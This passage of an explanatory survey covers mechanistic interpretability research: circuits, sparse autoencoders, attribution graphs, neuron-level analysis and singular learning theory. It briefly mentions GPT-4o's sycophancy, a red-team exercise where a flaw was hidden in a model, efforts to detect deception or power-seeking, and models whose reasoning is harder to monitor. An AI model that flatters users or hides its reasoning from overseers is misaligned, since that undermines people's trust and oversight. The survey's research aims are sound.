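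The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

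### Training networks to be easier to read

Nearly all the weights in an ordinary transformer are non-zero, so each part connects to almost every other part. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

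One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not analyzed, failed in the same way. This is better evidence than the extra sentence about Mary, because the prediction came from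 a detail of the mechanism and also held for other networks.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in sparse models have an identifiable role, which is not true of ordinary models. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, the usual tools for large models, don't require retraining the model, but some of the structure they reveal may come from the tools themselves.

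### Whether there is only one explanation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same kind of addition as Nanda and colleagues and reported two algorithms. Some networks added angles, like a clock. Others seemed to average the two numbers' points on a circle and work out the answer from the "pizza slice" the midpoint fell in. This second method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. As expected, these networks' scores depended on the distance between the two numbers. For one network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula only 75 per cent. Small changes in a network's design determined which algorithm it learned.

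The finding that two nearly identical networks can learn different algorithms for addition is now in dispute. If it is right, a circuit found in one language model may not carry over to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types of network carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the original trained networks and studied all the neurons for one frequency together. Both networks arranged the inputs in the same disc, the shape expected from the pizza method. The researchers conclude that the clock version is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This work makes it more plausible that similar networks learn similar circuits, but it also means that researchers are still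 revising their account of the best-understood network in the field.

One network can also have many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. One reading might be "A or B, but not both" and another "A without B, or B without A". When the experiment was repeated with other small networks, none had exactly one circuit with one reading.

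A function with only four possible inputs is easy to match in many ways, and the number of readings fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues searched for sets of connections that could choose the right name with everything else set to zero, and penalised overlap with sets they had already found. Two sets of over 1,100 connections each were correct every time but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many. However, removing either set from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though most of the other set was still there, so neither set acts as a backup for the other. A set of connections that can do a task alone may not be how the whole model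 does it.

Circuits also vary with the wording of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, and the two circuits worked on each other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that different phrasings activate different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are similar across examples but also across tasks, whereas circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

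Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. They point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics posit different basic quantities. But those formulations always make the same predictions, while two circuits that agree on the sentences a researcher tested might disagree on others. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model will do off-distribution.

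### Closer to anatomy than to Kepler

Interpretability researchers can remove part of a network and see what changes, whereas Kepler could only observe the planets. Circuits are causal mechanisms, so the objection that deep learning has only descriptive regularities is weaker against them than against scaling laws. They are more like William Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood (1628) than Kepler's laws. Harvey supported his account by tying cords round people's arms and watching which veins swelled. He had found a mechanism, although biology had no general theory to derive it from.

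Olah and colleagues accepted that interpretability was prescientific in Kuhn's sense and proposed treating it as a natural science, like cell biology. Circuits could be its foundation because claims about them are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They hoped that researchers could eventually break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits.

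Researchers used their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is part of what Soares asks for, but he also wants researchers to learn from networks how to write programs that nobody could write before. People already knew how to write programs for curve detection, addition, copying and closing quotations.

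The reach of such a science depends on whether the same circuits recur across models. If they don't, Olah and colleagues suggest, the field would resemble biology in a world where every species had cells with completely different parts, and biologists might study only the few species that matter most. Induction heads are the best evidence of recurrence, since they appear in models of many sizes. The evidence from the indirect-object circuit is less encouraging. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

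All the cases also involve small models. Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest training sparse models to imitate a larger model only on important behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. Apart from the larger size, this would be harder than their existing tasks because nobody has a comparable set of known correct answers about a model's goals. In each of the worked examples, the researchers knew the correct answer to every input and could generate thousands of test cases.

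## Interpretability in large language models

To find a circuit, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. In small networks they could mostly use whole attention heads or single neurons, but this was harder in language models. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons that stood for a single word or idea, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones. Researchers have since tried several replacements for the neuron, and by late 2026 some had gone back to neurons.

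### Superposition

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It could give them these directions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

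When only the first feature is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). A later part of the network reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results, which gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the final readings are correct: 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. If the first two features are active together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two reads as 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. If each feature is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one token in a million.

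The first neuron in this example is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

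### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a second network may be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's list of activations, x, and tries to rewrite it as a short sum of directions from a long dictionary. It first gives each direction a strength,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Gradient descent learns the directions, the detectors eᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c by minimising

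|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features, and engineers choose λ to set how strong this penalty is. The formula doesn't reward features that people can understand, so finding that many of them were understandable was a real discovery.

Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. They hoped that the next big obstacle to understanding large models would be "engineering rather than science". Anthropic then found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Amodei suspects that even a small model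 has at least a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

The penalty on using features can also make an autoencoder learn features that the model doesn't have. Suppose the first two features in the two-neuron example often occur together. An autoencoder with the three correct directions uses two features at strength 1 to represent this combination, so its penalty is 2λ. If it adds a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the same activations with one feature at strength 1, and the penalty falls to λ. Training therefore favours the dictionary with the invented feature.

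### Tracing two answers

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out a way to follow the steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict what a model's neurons will add to each token's list of numbers. It uses a small set of active features to do so.
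2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives them a "replacement model".
3. For one prompt, they fix the pattern of attention as it was in the original model and add corrections for whatever the features get wrong. Each feature's input is then a simple sum, to which an earlier feature contributes its activation times the weight of the connection.
4. They draw the largest contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

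Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents results for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

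Another prompt gave the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end, because it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green" and didn't rhyme.

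These interventions are the best reason to trust the graphs, because the replacement model is a different network and predicts the same next token as the original only about half the time. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among these. Understanding one graph takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas current models reason over thousands. Since the method treats the attention pattern as fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another.

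### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In the same year, sparse autoencoders lost to a much simpler tool. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of a model's activations,

score = w · x + b

and engineers fit the weights w to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), tested whether autoencoders would help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the labelled ones. They did worse than ordinary probes, which were also cheap, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and bad data, but that simple methods did about as well.

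Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone has labelled, an autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out such uses, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 still calls autoencoders a valuable tool.

Other findings cast doubt on whether features are the natural parts of a network. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of a Llama model, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If the autoencoders were discovering features already in the model, more of them should match. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks whose parameters were still random, and these often got similar scores on the usual overall measures to those for trained networks.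 This may be because text already consists of many rare features, which even a random network largely preserves.

### The ambitious and pragmatic programmes

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the previous year moving away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models reason at length and act in complicated environments.

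Under the pragmatic programme, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a task with a checkable result, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind advises them to begin with the simplest methods, including reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda mentioned a case where simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, beat more complex methods. Nanda had already set a lower target a few months earlier, telling Robert Wiblin in an interview that people can't know everything a model is thinking, but that picking up 90 per cent of its concepts 90 per cent of the time would help if they combined it with other safeguards.

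*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of the OpenAI team that trained sparse models, defends the older aim of a full mechanistic account of how a model works. It compares this to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing out a few values at a time. The essay argues that a full account would help in the same way when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs. Researchers who know why a safety method works also have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working on a new kind of AI.

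One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. This is also a difficulty in practice. When researchers removed the main heads in the indirect-object circuit, backup heads took over. The commenter added that anyone who settles for strong but incomplete evidence is doing almost the same thing as the pragmatists. That is slightly overstated, since the two camps still spend their time differently, but certainty is no longer a reason to prefer the ambitious programme.

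Another objection to the pragmatists, from a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, is that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. This is fair, but the examples leave out all the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at breaking models into interpretable parts and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that look inside them more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has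 reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

### The return to neurons

The ambitious programme was losing support just as some researchers concluded that its task was easier than they had believed. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the paper's well-known example of superposition, in which a car feature is spread over dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons to recover the car. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

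The essay attributes most mixed neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to extensions of what it first detected as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training would see no connection between the letters and the phrase.

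Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network from *Zoom In*, with later improvements to its design but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the retrained one. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition implies instead that smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

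For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. A neuron's activation in a current model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 per cent of poles seemed to have one main job and about 7 per cent two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Bad tools can also make a neuron look less interpretable than it is. One tool assigned unrelated jobs to a neuron for the *Titanic* because it examined only the preceding words, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

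A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in another Qwen model. In this model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

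These sparsity figures come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model needed per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction therefore means considering about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest, however clean each neuron is. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

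Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, changed the question. Most earlier work had described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. They looked at what it then adds to the token's list of numbers, which is always

(activation) × (a fixed list of numbers)

One neuron in a small Llama model fires for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards "John".

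Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. They interpreted the neurons' contributions with the Jacobian lens, which measures how changes inside a model affect its later processing, averaged over many positions in text. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noise from some positions corrupts that average, and they offer an improved version of the lens.

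Neurons also have some practical use. In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by automated search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Because neurons are already part of the model, researchers don't have to train a second network and work out which of its features are real.

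### A science without an agreed unit

Another option in the dispute between neurons and features is to describe activations in sentences, which requires no list of basic parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to turn activations into a written description and another to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly require the description to be faithful.

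Chemistry made progress for decades despite a comparable dispute over atomic weights. John Dalton thought that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. Eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen, so on his formula an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, while on the modern formula, H₂O, it weighs 16 times as much. Chemists could predict the weights of ingredients with either formula. They had more trouble seeing how the elements were related, and the periodic table came only after most chemists had agreed on atomic weights in the 1860s.

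Some results in interpretability hold even when researchers change the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of question about a city, its state and the capital using neurons, without a transcoder. They again found a separate step from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering that step.

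Claims that a model lacks something are less reliable than claims that it contains something. A finding that no feature for deception was active means little if a second autoencoder, trained on the same data, would learn different features. Estimates of how much of a model researchers have explained have the same problem. Even if they have found 30 million features, they can't know what fraction of the total that is, because the total depends on the autoencoder.

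There may also be no single correct unit. Biologists study molecules, cells and organs without asking which is fundamental, and Lindsey's team now studies models at several levels of abstraction. A mathematician commenting on the ambitious programme raised the possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but none that covers them all. They would then need to know which explanation applied before they could predict what a model would do on an unfamiliar input. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's founders wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Accurate descriptions of neurons on ordinary text are only indirect evidence that researchers could do this.

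### Whether the field has a paradigm

In January 2025, researchers from at least a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, published a long list of unsolved problems in interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the description, and it identifies problems at every stage. For instance, sparse autoencoders break up a model's activations but do not explain how the model's parameters produce those activations.

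Lee Sharkey nevertheless argued later that year, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, that the field has had a paradigm from the start. This paradigm, inherited from neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks, is the idea that networks represent features and compute with them. Neurons and dictionaries that don't fit this idea are then anomalies, Kuhn's term for results that a paradigm should explain but doesn't. Sharkey thinks enough anomalies have accumulated to put the field in crisis, which in Kuhn's scheme can happen only to a field that has a paradigm. Sharkey proposes resolving the crisis by breaking up the networks' parameters.

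Cammarata's essay suggests a different reading, because it describes direct study of neurons as "normal science", Kuhn's name for routine work within a paradigm. If Cammarata is right, the crisis came partly from a misread example and weak tools. Researchers on all sides agree that supporting a claim about a mechanism requires intervening on it and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. That is more agreement than Kuhn found among early students of light. But they don't agree on what would count as a complete explanation of a model, so "paradigm" fits their methods better than their theory.

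Most sceptics care less about the philosopher's label than about whether the field makes progress. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers several of their objections. Some think good models will inevitably be too complex to explain. Potts replies that people built these systems and that they are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study. Others say that interpretability has not improved any models. Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and that research on how transformers keep track of word order helped them handle much longer texts. Some of these examples rely on a broad definition of interpretability that includes almost any close analysis of a network.

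Potts makes his largest concession on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and would develop interpretability over the long term for when such tests begin to fail. Interpretability has since been used in safety work, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions in the audit of a Claude model before its release.

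### How far there is to go

Yudkowsky and Soares, who estimate that the field is 1/50th to 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be, set a stricter standard for understanding. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use the example of Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained each number and added "and nothing else." Interpretability researchers usually show only that a number is related to a concept, much as biochemists might link a protein to Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say the field has not reached a thousandth of the level of understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, but admit that they did not calculate either estimate.

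They apply the same standard to the model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Transluce had collected the text that most strongly activated each position in the model and trained another AI to summarise it in English. These summaries allowed the researchers to recognise the dates and Bible verses. Yudkowsky applauded because he had never seen anyone find a mistaken influence inside a language model and remove it. But he writes that knowing something about millions of positions is different from knowing everything about one. The repair also did not help explain how language models converse like people.

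The later results on neurons allow a rough check on this. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and put back activations simulated from its written description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. A typical description therefore captures much of a neuron's role, but well short of all of it, whereas the figure for Deep Blue would be 100 per cent. The test covered only strong activations. The gap is wider for whole networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that there is a long way to go, though not their particular fractions, and safety may not require perfect knowledge of every number.

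They also think the field is small and has room to grow. They guess that in early 2025 it had about 0.1 per cent as many people and 0.01 per cent as much money as work on making AI more capable. A decade earlier they had urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. They doubt the field can catch up at its present pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

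Amodei agrees that the field is in a race but is more hopeful about the result. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high chance of finding a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that people could exploit. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within 5 to 10 years. He cited the pace of recent work, which had made it possible to identify millions of concepts in a model and trace its steps when nobody could do either a year earlier. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

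Amodei worried that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked for more researchers, for companies to disclose how they test their models, and for limits on chip exports to China, which he thought might give democracies a year or two to spare. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The team's move away from full decomposition is compatible with that goal, because detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of a network. But the move does mean that Amodei's scan, if it arrives on time, will probably come before researchers have settled what it shows.

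## Developmental interpretability

Cammarata's neuron for "do it yourself" makes sense only to someone who knows that it began as a detector for the letters "iy". Embryologists have similarly long found the body's anatomy easier to understand once they have watched it form. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and their colleagues want to study neural networks in this way. Their research organisation, Timaeus, announced in October 2023, calls the approach developmental interpretability. It relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book.

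### Accuracy against complexity

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It gives every possible setting w a starting probability φ(w), and each new data point raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well. After n data points, the probability of a setting is proportional to

φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

where L(w) is its average loss on the data. Adding this up over a region of similar settings gives the weight of the whole region, and minus the logarithm of that weight is the region's free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe proved that when n is large,

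F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the best setting in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the region's complexity. The remaining terms grow more slowly than log n.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second complexity. Suppose a network can reach a simple solution with L = 0.30 and λ = 10, or a complex one with L = 0.29 and λ = 50.

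| Data points | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,361 |
| 43,000 | 13,007 | 13,003 |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 29,576 |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, which happens at about 43,000 data points. Each difference of 1 in free energy multiplies the odds by 2.7, so over roughly 1,000 data points around the crossing, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. The learner's behaviour changes suddenly, although the data are of the same kind as before. Physicists would call this a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

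The coefficient λ measures how quickly good settings run out as the standard rises. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For small ε, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ (apart from a slowly varying factor in some cases). With one parameter and a loss of w², the acceptable settings cover a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near the minimum and gives a λ of 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

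In an ordinary statistical model, the data determine each of the d parameters, so λ is always d/2. Neural networks are "singular", which means that some changes to their parameters don't affect the output. If the output depends only on the sum u + v, for example, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the pair contributes 1/2 to λ instead of 1. Two solutions in the same network can differ in how freely their parameters can change without affecting the output, so one can be simpler than the other. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) also proves a link between λ and how short a description of a network can be.

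### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Deriving λ exactly takes a separate mathematical analysis for each kind of model. Even for networks with three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) offers only upper limits. For anything larger, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of one trained setting, w*:

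1. They start at w* and take steps of gradient descent with random noise added to each step.
2. They add a pull back towards w*, so that the walk stays nearby.
3. They average the loss over the settings the walk visits and calculate

λ̂ = nβ (average loss − L(w*))

β controls how strongly the walk is biased toward low losses. When many directions are flat, the walk can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. In the simplest case, with one parameter, a loss of w² and no pull, the average squared distance from the minimum is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives λ̂ = 1/2.

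The definition strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Researchers use the estimate during training anyway, on the grounds that it has been stable in practice.

### Stages in small networks

Theory and experiment match most closely in a network small enough to analyse on paper. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied networks that represent six features in two dimensions, much like the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees. The solutions are mostly regular polygons with a feature at each corner. A pentagon leaves out one feature and has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. A hexagon includes all six and has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The researchers derived both values of λ mathematically. Including the sixth feature fixes three more parameters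 (two coordinates and an offset), and each adds 1/2 to λ.

Watanabe's formula therefore favours the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian probabilities and found the main transition they had predicted. They then trained the networks by gradient descent, and the loss fell in steps while the estimated λ rose at each step. They proposed that a corresponding transition in Bayesian learning underlies every such jump in training.

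In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in two larger networks, one of them a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. The two parts of the induction circuit formed in the third and fourth.

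The other network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. It first made the best guess possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it had trained on. λ fell during some stages of these runs, so development does not always move from simpler to more complex solutions.

Hoogland and colleagues first chose the boundaries between stages and then searched many measurements for changes that matched, so some of the matches are probably coincidences. However, networks with other random starting values went through similar stages, and standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries in the smaller network.

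A single λ for the whole network can't show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) therefore estimates λ for one attention head at a time, and for particular kinds of text, in the same 3-million-parameter model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and later diverged by head type.

### Measuring the influence of data

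In 2025 the programme turned from how complex a part is to which data shaped it. A susceptibility, a term from physics, measures how strongly a system responds to a small push, such as the change in a material's magnetisation when someone applies a magnetic field. Here the push is a small increase in the share of one kind of text in the training data:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

φ is a quantity the researcher wants to follow, such as how far the loss rises when only one head's parameters vary. ℓ is the loss on a particular token in its context, L is the loss on all the data, and Cov is the covariance over nearby parameter settings. More of that text would shift probability towards the settings that predict it relatively well. If φ is higher in those settings, its average goes up, so χ is positive. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from one random walk near the trained network, without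 training it again.

In *Structural Inference* (2025), the strongest pattern in the susceptibilities of a small language model separated the ends of words from their beginnings. Infants also have to learn early to divide speech into words. Another pattern picked out the induction circuit, even though its attention heads had not been labelled beforehand.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extends this to the whole of training. It compares each token in its context to a cell, and the token's susceptibilities for the model's 16 heads to the cell's pattern of active genes. A program then reduces each token's 16 susceptibilities to a point on a two-dimensional map. The map widens as the induction circuit forms, and grows a "fin" of spacing-related tokens. The same kinds of token ended up in similar places in four separately trained models. Reducing the data to two dimensions can distort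 distances, so the map's shape is weak evidence, but the widening also appears in the original susceptibilities.

### Choosing what a network learns

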